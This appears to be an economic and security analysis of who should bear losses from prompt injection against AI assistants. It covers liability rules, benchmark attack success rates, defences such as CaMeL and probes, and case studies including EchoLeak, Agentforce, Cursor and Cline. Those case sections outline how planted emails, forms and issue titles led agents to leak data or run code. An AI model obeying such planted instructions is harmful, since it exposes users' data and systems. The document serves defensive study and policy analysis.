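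The same could happen with models. Suppose several providers say they have made the $10 million fix, and integrators believe that half are telling the truth. The claim is then worth $7,500 to an integrator, half of the fix's real value. An honest provider can still cover its costs at that price, but one that skips the work collects the same $7,500 and keeps the $10 million. As more providers skip it, the claim loses value. Once integrators think fewer than a third of the claims are true, they will pay less than $5,000, and an honest provider loses money. Eventually nobody makes the fix, even though integrators want it and could afford it.

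An integrator with the safeguard would suffer an attack about once in 80 years on the weaker model and once in 200 years on the better one, so after a few years without an attack, it would have learned almost nothing about which model it had bought.

Independent testing is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on who pays for it. Anderson compares two schemes for evaluating secure products. Under the American government's older Orange Book scheme, the government tested products it intended to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories to test their products, which gave them a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria evaluations and found none satisfactory.

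A provider could also show its confidence by promising, for example, to pay $1 million after each successful attack to any integrator that had kept its safeguard in place. This promise would cost the provider $25 million a year without the fix, or $12,500 per integrator, compared with $10 million a year with it. The $15 million difference is more than the fix costs, so integrators could reasonably infer that a provider making this promise had fixed the flaw. Without such a promise, integrators have to judge a provider by its claims and whatever tests they can run.

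Providers might not prioritize security even if buyers could measure it. Anderson argues that in markets where being early brings large advantages, it is rational to ship a product first and secure it later. Software platforms also compete for developers, who tend to dislike mandatory security because it makes their work harder. A model provider that forced every assistant to ask for approval before sending a file might lose integrators to a more permissive competitor.

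### The case for leaving the loss with integrators

An integrator decides what its product can read and do, and it knows what a mistake would cost. The same model might summarise press releases for one company and handle medical records for another. If integrators bear the loss, the company handling medical records has a reason to buy stronger safeguards, while the one summarising press releases can sensibly do without them. A provider would have to set one price or one rule for both, or learn a great deal about each customer's business.

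Competition also pushes integrators to be careful. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each win business from the others.

Liability placed on the user of a model can also change how its maker designs it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models an AI company whose tool works less well for disadvantaged patients and a physician who is liable if relying on the tool leads to the wrong treatment. In this setting, physicians can rely on the tool too much when liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because liability affects both how the company designs the tool and how cautious physicians are. Liability meant to protect disadvantaged patients can also make physicians stop using AI for them. An integrator's liability could similarly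 lead its provider to improve the model, or lead the integrator to drop a useful feature.

The main weakness of this allocation is that integrators cannot retrain the model. Anderson's general rule is that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers if it fails. He illustrates it with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of liability.

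Integrators have more control than those bank customers, who had none over the machines. The comparison fits the weakness in the model itself well, but it fits the assistant's permissions badly because integrators can set those.

### The case for provider liability, and its costs

A provider can protect all 2,000 integrators with one piece of work, at a cost of $5,000 per integrator. It also sees attacks on many customers, so it can use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. Above all, provider liability does not require integrators to measure robustness. Shavell shows that when sellers must pay for all the harm they cause, they take proper care even if customers misjudge the risk, because the sellers' own costs depend on the actual risk.

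Prices would rise if the provider fully compensated every loss. Integrators would have no financial reason to keep a $15,000 safeguard, but the provider would still make the fix because it would cut its payments from $100 million to $60 million. Including the fix, the provider's total cost of $70 million would add $35,000 to each integrator's bill, an increase of 29%. However, each integrator had been spending $40,000 on safeguards and losses, so the average integrator would come out $5,000 ahead.

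If a provider charged all its customers for protection, an integrator with a harmless product would be paying for something it hardly needed, and might switch to a provider that offered no protection. The provider could instead charge more for models connected to private files and outgoing mail, much as insurers charge more for riskier drivers, but it would have to check what each customer had connected.

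Provider liability could also make providers withdraw useful features. If a provider pays for every hijacked assistant but earns little extra from letting assistants send email, it has a reason to forbid sending email. That would be the right decision if the feature causes more harm than it is worth. Otherwise, the provider could keep the feature and charge a separate fee to cover the expected losses.

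In Tsoy's model, new legal liability, such as fines for harm that nobody previously paid for, can also discourage investment. Fines make safety work more valuable but make the whole business less profitable. Investment rises if training can remove most of the harm, but may fall if it cannot. This is a concern for prompt injection, which training may never eliminate. Very strict requirements could even drive a provider out of the market.

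Careless integrators are the most serious problem. With full compensation, they drop their safeguards, and the total cost is $70 million instead of $60 million. Posner cites research on a similar effect in workplaces, where guaranteed compensation for injuries may have made workers less careful. Integrators would still have some reason to take care, because compensation rarely makes up for lost customers and a damaged reputation. Even if they drop their safeguards, the total cost in this example is $10 million lower under full provider liability than with no fix.

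### Keeping both sides careful

If both sides can reduce a loss, it seems natural to make both pay part of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's work to AI agents and concludes that exempting a party that could reduce the harm encourages that party to invest too little in doing so. Reed and colleagues reach a similar view about regulation, because giving one company every duty makes it answer for things it neither knows about nor controls.

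No fixed split of the losses makes both sides act, though. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that a party that bears only a fraction of the loss gets only that fraction of the benefit from preventing it. In the invented market, the fix costs $10 million and prevents $30 million in losses, so the provider will act only if it bears at least a third of the losses. Once the fix is in place, the safeguard costs $15,000 and prevents $20,000 in losses, so integrators will keep it only if they bear at least three-quarters. Those two minimum shares add up to more than 100%.

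Liability based on fault can do better. Suppose the provider must compensate an integrator only if the provider skipped the fix and the integrator had kept its safeguard. A provider that skipped the fix would face $50 million in claims, which it could avoid by spending $10 million on the fix. Each integrator would then bear its own remaining losses, so it would keep the safeguard, which saves more than it costs. With both precautions in place, the total cost falls to $60 million. Posner also points to research showing that liability for negligence reduces real accidents, including car accidents.

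The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for fault, under which a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. A provider that skipped the $10 million fix would be negligent by this test, because the fix was expected to prevent $30 million in harm, but a real arbitrator would not have these figures. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that when different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, it is hard to prove how much each contributed to a loss. It suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, under which each contributor owes a share unless it can show otherwise. That would help claimants because the companies, which have the evidence, would have to produce it.

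Contracts for ordinary goods deal with the same problem through partial warranties. The buyer cannot see how well the seller made the product, and the seller cannot see how carefully the buyer uses it, a problem economists call double moral hazard. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) uses this to explain why warranties cover only part of a buyer's loss. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988), the best warranty balances the seller's incentive to build a good product against the buyer's incentive to look after it.

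An integrator's relationship with a model provider resembles a manufacturer's with a parts supplier. *Quality Implications of Warranties in a Supply Chain* finds that a warranty based on failures after sale can produce the ideal quality if the manufacturer's own quality is visible and only the supplier's is hidden. A provider that could verify an integrator's safeguards would therefore risk much less by promising to pay for damage from attacks.

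### Losses that neither company bears

So far the integrators have borne every loss, but some of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the 20,000 people whose records leaked. Suppose that requiring a person to approve each outgoing file would cost an integrator $12,000 a year, save it $8,000 and save outsiders another $10,000. The approval step would save $18,000, but the integrator won't pay for it because it would lose $4,000 a year. Bargaining with the provider doesn't help, because neither company gains from protecting outsiders. A contract can therefore be ideal for both companies and still leave too much risk.

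Anderson describes the same problem with home computers. People might spend $100 on software to protect their own machine, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack somebody else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this reasoning to checking what AI agents do. A company that bears only a fraction of the harm its agents cause will check them too little. It also ignores how the tools and knowledge produced by its checking benefit everyone else.

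Making companies liable to outsiders would correct this, and would also raise the price of risky products so that fewer people bought them. In Shavell's example, a taxi company that must pay for injured pedestrians raises its fares. Negligence law would not raise fares in this way, because a careful taxi company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. But Shavell proves that when victims' behaviour also affects the risk, no rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives about both how careful to be and how much of the activity to do.

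Liability also gives little incentive to an integrator that cannot pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this "judgment-proof" problem among young companies selling AI legal services, which have reason to ignore any liability beyond their assets. Suppose an integrator has $300,000 in assets and a one-in-40 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. It can lose only $300,000, so its own expected loss is $7,500 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $3,750 a year to the integrator, so it will not spend $15,000 on one. If the loss occurs, its victims will bear the remaining $1.7 million. Any integrator with less than $1.2 million in assets would make the same choice about the safeguard.

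One remedy is to require risky companies to carry insurance or post a bond, as *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests for companies whose agents act inside other companies' platforms. Another is to let victims collect full damages from any negligent company that can pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes this for companies that deploy generative AI and for their users, and argues that stronger incentives to make AI safe would justify slower deployment. Its research with mock jurors suggests that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to get the victim paid. If the rule also covered model providers, they would have a reason to check whether their customers could pay for an accident, and they might refuse to serve small customers.

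### Providers that sell their own applications

Most large providers sell assistants of their own, so they bear some injection losses themselves. Suppose a provider's own email assistant loses $12 million a year to attacks, and the fix would cut those losses by 60%, as it does for integrators with safeguards. The provider would save $7.2 million, so it would need only $2.8 million from the 2,000 integrators, or $1,400 each, to make the fix worthwhile. If its own losses were above about $16.7 million, it would make the fix without charging integrators, and they would benefit even if they could not measure the improvement.

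That works only if the provider puts the fix into the shared model. It could instead build better permission controls only into its own assistant, which would reduce its losses and give it an advantage over integrators' assistants.

A provider could also use security as an excuse to restrict competitors. For example, it might let its own assistant send email but block assistants built on its API from doing so. *Delegation Rights* calls this "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" and would make platforms responsible for it. Anderson gives an older example of security technology used for a commercial purpose. Some printers checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine and quietly printed at lower quality if a competitor had made it. Integrators would find it hard to tell whether a restriction protected their customers or the provider's sales, because a provider with honest security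 concerns might impose the same rule.

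## What experiments show about who can reduce injection risk

Tests published in 2026 show that providers and integrators can each reduce injection risk considerably, but by different means. On one major benchmark, a Claude model followed planted instructions in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, an improvement no integrator could have made. Yet a stronger attacker got through the same model's defences in nearly every coding scenario. An integrator can restrict what its product does after the model follows a planted instruction. This also works against attacks not yet invented, but the product usually completes fewer tasks.

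### Why a 1% success rate is not low

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instructions. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

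| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker needs ten times as many attempts to have the same odds of success against a model that is ten times as resistant. That is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour of skilled work, but not if it only means sending another email. Either way, the extra attempts give the provider and the integrator more chances to notice the attack.

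The formula can overstate what repeated attempts achieve, because real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some targets evidently resist no matter how often the attacker tries.

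Dependence between attempts can also make very large losses more likely. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 inboxes with AI assistants, and the attack has a 1% success rate. If the outcomes were independent, about ten assistants would be hijacked. If every assistant used the same model with the same settings, the email might work on nearly all of them or on none. The average is the same, but the second case includes a small chance of nearly 1,000 leaks at once.

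### What providers have achieved

Only the provider can retrain a closed model. Google DeepMind (2025) described retraining Gemini to resist injection. An automated attacker generated planted instructions aimed at sensitive information, and the company used these examples to train the model to ignore such instructions and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek reported that in one email scenario, an attack that repeatedly revises its wording to find a version that works succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which is still too often to trust the model with a mailbox.

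OpenAI has automated the same cycle of attack and repair. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models before their wider release. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in results updated in August. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, averaging 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the related model Terra and 2.94% against Luna. If attempts at 3.77% were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 tries.

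The best comparison between providers comes from a public competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Competitors had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 2026).

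Gray Swan then built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks used in its competitions, choosing ones that worked well across different models. It set them in 37 scenarios, where an attack succeeds if it causes serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the results and those of Anthropic's other injection tests.

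| Fable 5.1 test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Did the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | No, fixed attacks |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | No, fixed attacks |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, or 12.80% with detectors | To the scenarios and earlier Claude models, but not to Fable 5.1 |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07%, with or without detectors | Yes, to the test cases |
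| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, or 0% with all safeguards | No, reused attacks that worked on an older Claude model |

The benchmark rows give the chance of at least one success within the given number of attempts, while the other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The two kinds of figure are therefore not directly comparable.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. Such large differences suggest that training choices matter a good deal and that the current rates can be lowered. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general misuse filters on and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

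The rate for Fable 5.1 is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so two or three more successes would have changed it noticeably.

Providers have improved quickly at defending models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. VentureBeat reported that injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts when safeguards were added. By September, attackers with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large improvement.

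But newer models are not always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes researchers who concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 has improved too, which matters to integrators that process large volumes of mail and can't afford a top model for every message.

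### When the attacker gets better

In the coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios.

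Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically powerful, because a real attacker could not practise on the exact scenario and would risk detection with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for a product with unusual tools and private instructions, but weaker for a popular product, which an attacker can buy and practise on privately.

Filters can also fail against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An integrator that buys a filter because it stopped old attacks in a test may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

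Anthropic's detectors, which it calls probes, inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the harder coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without the detectors. The detectors would therefore protect a company well against someone who tries once, but do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying.

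The same test exposed a problem that only the provider could fix. When Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity misuse blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the harder test. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The requests that triggered the filter may also have contained the strongest attacks, so Fable 5.1 would not necessarily have resisted them all. Still, the misuse filter sent requests to a model more vulnerable to prompt injection, and integrators could not change which model Anthropic used as the substitute.

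### Choices the integrator makes about the model

An integrator can choose which model to use, though it cannot train it. In the harder coding test without detectors, attacks succeeded 19.47% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5, a larger model. Both used extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it acts. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would have prevented more successful attacks than adding Anthropic's detectors to Fable 5.1 did. With detectors on, the rates were much closer, at 15.76% for Sonnet 5 and 18.21% for Opus 5.

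The integrator often also controls whether the model uses thinking. When operating a computer, Opus 5 followed planted instructions in 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. In the harder coding test, turning thinking off roughly doubled the rate for Sonnet 5 but slightly lowered it for Opus 5. An integrator that disables thinking to save money or time might therefore make its product easier to hijack, and would have to test its own configuration to find out.

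The strongest protection may not come with the API. The 0% result for web browsing required auto mode, which combines Anthropic's detectors with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. Auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code and Cowork. An integrator that calls the same model from its own software should check which of these defences it gets, because the figure for its product may be closer to 2.64%.

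### Narrow permissions and human approval

Some measures work even when the model has been fooled, and the integrator can take them without access to the model's training. If the email assistant can reply only to people already in the conversation, it can't follow a planted instruction to send records to a new address. The integrator can also block the step that reads strangers' mail from accessing the customer database, or let the assistant draft emails but not send them.

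Google has combined such measures with training in its Gemini products. Google says its defenses include filters that look for planted instructions, removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. Removing links matters because a link can carry private data out of a conversation. An integrator could build similar protections around any provider's model.

There is some evidence that protections against injection help. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that a planted email or calendar invitation could make a Gemini assistant switch on appliances in a user's home or reveal the user's location. After Google introduced protections aimed at these attacks, the researchers reassessed the risk and concluded that it could fall to between very low and medium. Google controlled both the model and the assistant, so the result does not separate a provider's contribution from an integrator's.

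Human approval is harder to assess. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests were presumably legitimate, so this doesn't prove that users were careless, but it fits the Frontier Model Forum's concern about an illusion of oversight. Asking less often may therefore work better. In October 2025, Anthropic had reported that confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. An integrator could also reduce requests from the email assistant by requiring approval only for attachments and new recipients.

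### CaMeL and its price

CaMeL, the design from Google and ETH Zurich described earlier, applies narrow permissions to each piece of data. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues divide the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but cannot use any tools.

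Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the invoice in Maria's latest email and forward it to the accounts department. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, extracts the invoice, and sends it to accounts. It does this before either model has read the email, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step or change the recipient.

The recipient is not always known in advance. If the user asks the assistant to send the invoice to "the address Maria gives", that address has to come from the email, and an attacker might have planted it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it, so a rule could forbid sending a confidential file to an address taken from an outside message, or require the user's approval first.

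The researchers tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. It completed 77% of them with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The integrator's assistant would therefore fail at about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Because the guarantee does not depend on a detector, an attacker who tries 1,000 times is no more likely to break a rule.

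The guarantee applies only to what the rules cover, so planted text can still make the quarantined model summarise an email falsely, and a user who acts on the summary may lose money. Someone also has to write the rules, and rules that are too strict produce many approval requests.

CaMeL is also expensive to run, since it used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. If that nearly tripled the email integrator's $120,000 API bill, the integrator would pay more than $200,000 extra a year, about four times the $50,000 annual loss assumed for each integrator in the invented market. It could reduce the cost by using a cheaper model as the quarantined reader, or by using CaMeL only for tasks that combine strangers' text with sensitive files. Most small companies would do better to start with a simple rule on recipients.

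Agents that operate a computer are harder to protect this way because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) tries to solve this by having a trusted model plan every step in advance, with alternative branches for what might appear on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a standard test. Planted text could not add new steps to the plan, but an attacker who altered the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, so the system needed further protection. For these agents, the provider's training currently reduces usefulness far less than the integrator's strictest option does.

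### What the tests leave out

The benchmark scores a company might use to choose a model go out of date as attackers learn. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on that model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Within six weeks, the figure had risen to 4.8%, most likely because the September results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

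A system can be vulnerable even if no attack succeeds in testing. No attack succeeded in 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but a true success rate of almost 0.3% could produce the same result. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once. The attacks were also developed against an older model without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after studying the new defences. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that weak attacks "do little to inform us" about a system's susceptibility.

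Small differences in set-up can make test results misleading. Gray Swan found that some tests of Claude models labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on because the API's default had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures, but an integrator who compared models before then would have relied on the wrong ones.

Providers also choose which tests to publish. In June, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and shown how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI had published one score for known attacks through connectors, Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo. An integrator choosing a model that month could not have compared all four using the companies' own figures.

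No benchmark tests the integrator's own product. The email assistant's instructions, tools and customer files could each make an attack easier or harder. A success rate also doesn't measure how many people will attack the product or how much each successful attack will cost. A 0.1% rate could mean one serious leak in a decade for an obscure scheduling tool and one a week for a popular assistant that receives thousands of hostile emails. Only records of real incidents could show which frequency is closer to the truth.

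### One least-cost avoider or two

For some products, such as a tool that only summarises documents, the integrator can clearly prevent the loss more cheaply than the provider. In other cases the provider has the only practical remedy, as with the older model that answered in place of Fable 5.1. Browser and computer agents also depend heavily on the provider, because the integrator's strictest defences remove so much of what the agents can do.

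Both the provider and the integrator of the email assistant can reduce its injection risk. It is still unknown which of them gets more protection per dollar, because providers publish attack success rates but rarely what it cost to lower them.

The second precaution can still be worth adding after the first. Suppose attackers send the assistant 100 planted emails a year, the model follows 1% of them, and each success would cause the $2 million loss. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 63%. It falls to 9.5% if either the provider makes the model ten times as resistant or the integrator blocks nine out of ten harmful actions. If both act and their defences fail independently, it falls to 1%. The second precaution prevents fewer leaks than the first, but it still saves about $170,000 a year in expected losses, more than the integrator's entire API bill. An attacker who looks for messages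 that defeat both defences at once would reduce that saving.

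## How providers and integrators have responded to reported injection flaws

In eight publicly reported cases from 2025 and 2026, vendors usually fixed a prompt injection flaw when the harm was clear and they could stop it by changing ordinary software. When the problem was mainly that a model had obeyed planted text, they were more likely to add a warning, dispute the report or decline to act. No provider announced a change to its model in response to any of the eight cases. Integrators fixed their products at least as fast as providers fixed theirs, so selling a product under its own name does not seem to be enough to make a provider fix it quickly.

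### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim named the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*.

The email's instructions read like an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection detector let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot about company business, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. It wrote confidential details into the web address of an image and put the image in its answer. Microsoft's filter for outside links missed the address because the link used a less common format. The employee's software then tried to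 load the image automatically. Another rule blocked images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams address, and that service delivered the data.

Microsoft had started work on a fix by April, deployed it on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. There was therefore no known loss to cover.

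The reported changes strip certain links and images from outside content and let customers restrict Copilot's use of external mail. They make it harder to get hostile text into Copilot or extract data from it, but they don't improve the model's ability to distinguish instructions from document content.

Microsoft had already fixed a similar leak in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a researcher found in February 2024 that a planted email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and Aim reported another way to leak data about six months later. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) called the new attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products.

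It can still make sense to block one attack route at a time. The zero-click version of EchoLeak needed several defences to fail in turn, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it. Some repairs also last longer than others. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer displaying links. This is less convenient for users, but it leaves no link filter for an attacker to bypass.

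### Seven other cases

| Product | Whose product | Reported | Response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Provider's | January 2025 | Fixed May 2025 | Filters on links, images and outside mail |
| Git connector | Connector, made by Anthropic | June 2025 | Fixed September and December 2025 | One tool removed, stricter checks on others |
| Cursor | Integrator's | 7 July 2025 | Fixed 29 July 2025 | Approval needed to create sensitive settings files |
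| Salesforce Agentforce | Integrator's | 28 July 2025 | Fixed 8 September 2025 | Data can go only to trusted web addresses |
| Gemini | Provider's | 18 September 2025 | Declined | Nothing |
| Claude Code Security Review | Provider's | October 2025 | Bounty paid November 2025 | Documentation |
| Cline | Integrator's | 1 January 2026 | Fixed 9 February 2026 | Vulnerable bot removed |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Provider's | By March 2026 | Dismissed, then bounty paid March 2026 | Not announced |

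Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs on models from OpenAI and other companies, lets businesses build agents that work with their sales records. The security firm Noma hid instructions in a web form for prospective customers. An agent that later processed the form could write sales records into the address of an image, much as Copilot had. Noma paid $5 for a lapsed domain that was still on Salesforce's list of approved sites. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses.

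Cursor is a coding tool that relies heavily on other companies' models. Aim found that a planted Slack message could make Cursor's agent create a settings file that ran an attacker's commands on the developer's computer. Cursor wrote a fix the next day and released it three weeks later.

The connector in the table links models to Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. An attacker could use a poisoned code repository to exploit three flaws in the connector against the person using it. The flaws were ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check which folders a command could reach, and Anthropic could repair them without changing a model. The last repair came about six months after the report.

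The best evidence on the effect of publicity comes from Cline, another coding tool. Cline used a bot running on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction planted in a report's title could make the bot run an attacker's code, which could then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times but got no reply. After he published the flaw on 9 February, Cline removed the bot within about an hour.

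Cline then failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. Eight days later, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline that installed another AI agent without permission. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. The added agent was not destructive, but some developers had to check and clean their machines. No compensation has come to light, so they seem to have paid for that work themselves.

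### Warnings and refusals

The researcher Aonan Guan found the same weakness in three coding agents that work inside GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each agent read titles, comments or descriptions that strangers could write, and an attacker could use that text to make the agent reveal secret keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the companies responded.

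In October 2025, Anthropic received the report on Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic confirmed that the attack could steal GitHub credentials and raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. In November it paid Guan $100 and added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report on its Copilot Agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount for the flaw in its Gemini tool.

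None of the three companies published an advisory or obtained a CVE number. Security scanners look for CVE numbers, so an integrator running an old version might never learn that it was exposed. Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool and Khan's on Cline's bot both used text planted on GitHub to take over an agent running on Claude. A public advisory about Guan's attack might have led Cline to check its own bot.

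Anthropic's $100 response can reasonably be defended, because the tool runs in the customer's GitHub account with permissions that the customer grants and Anthropic cannot reduce. But a remedy that depends on every customer reading the documentation is hard to justify for a flaw with a severity score of 9.4.

Google gave the clearest refusal to fix a reported flaw. In September 2025, the security firm FireTail reported that Gemini followed instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google replied that the attack relied on social engineering and that it would take no action. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack, apparently by cleaning the text first. Google therefore had a workable fix available for its own product. Four months later, researchers at Miggo Security showed that calendar invitations with hidden instructions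 could still make Gemini act against its users.

### Who paid for known losses

Researchers reported nearly all of these flaws and took only test data in their demonstrations, so there was usually no loss for providers and integrators to divide. Even the Cline incident did not lead to a published cost figure or a claim against Anthropic.

The Next Web mentions a much larger loss. Attackers altered the memory of a company's purchasing agent so that it would approve orders of up to $500,000, when its real limit was $10,000. The agent approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article does not name the company or the agent's supplier, or say who bore the loss. It also does not explain how the attackers reached the agent's memory, so this may not have been a prompt injection.

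A company that loses money to an injection attack has good reasons to keep quiet. It may be negotiating with its insurer, customers and provider at the same time, and most disputes with providers go to private arbitration. There is no public case of a provider paying an integrator for an injection loss. The standard terms make such payments unlikely, but any made through confidential settlements would not be publicly known.

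### Whether a vendor's own name speeds up the fix

Microsoft and Anthropic took longer to fix injection flaws in their own products than Salesforce, Cursor and Cline did, which suggests that concern for reputation did not make vendors hurry. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and Anthropic took between three and six months to fix its Git connector. Salesforce took 42 days and Cursor took 22. Cline took 39 days, nearly all of them before the flaw became public.

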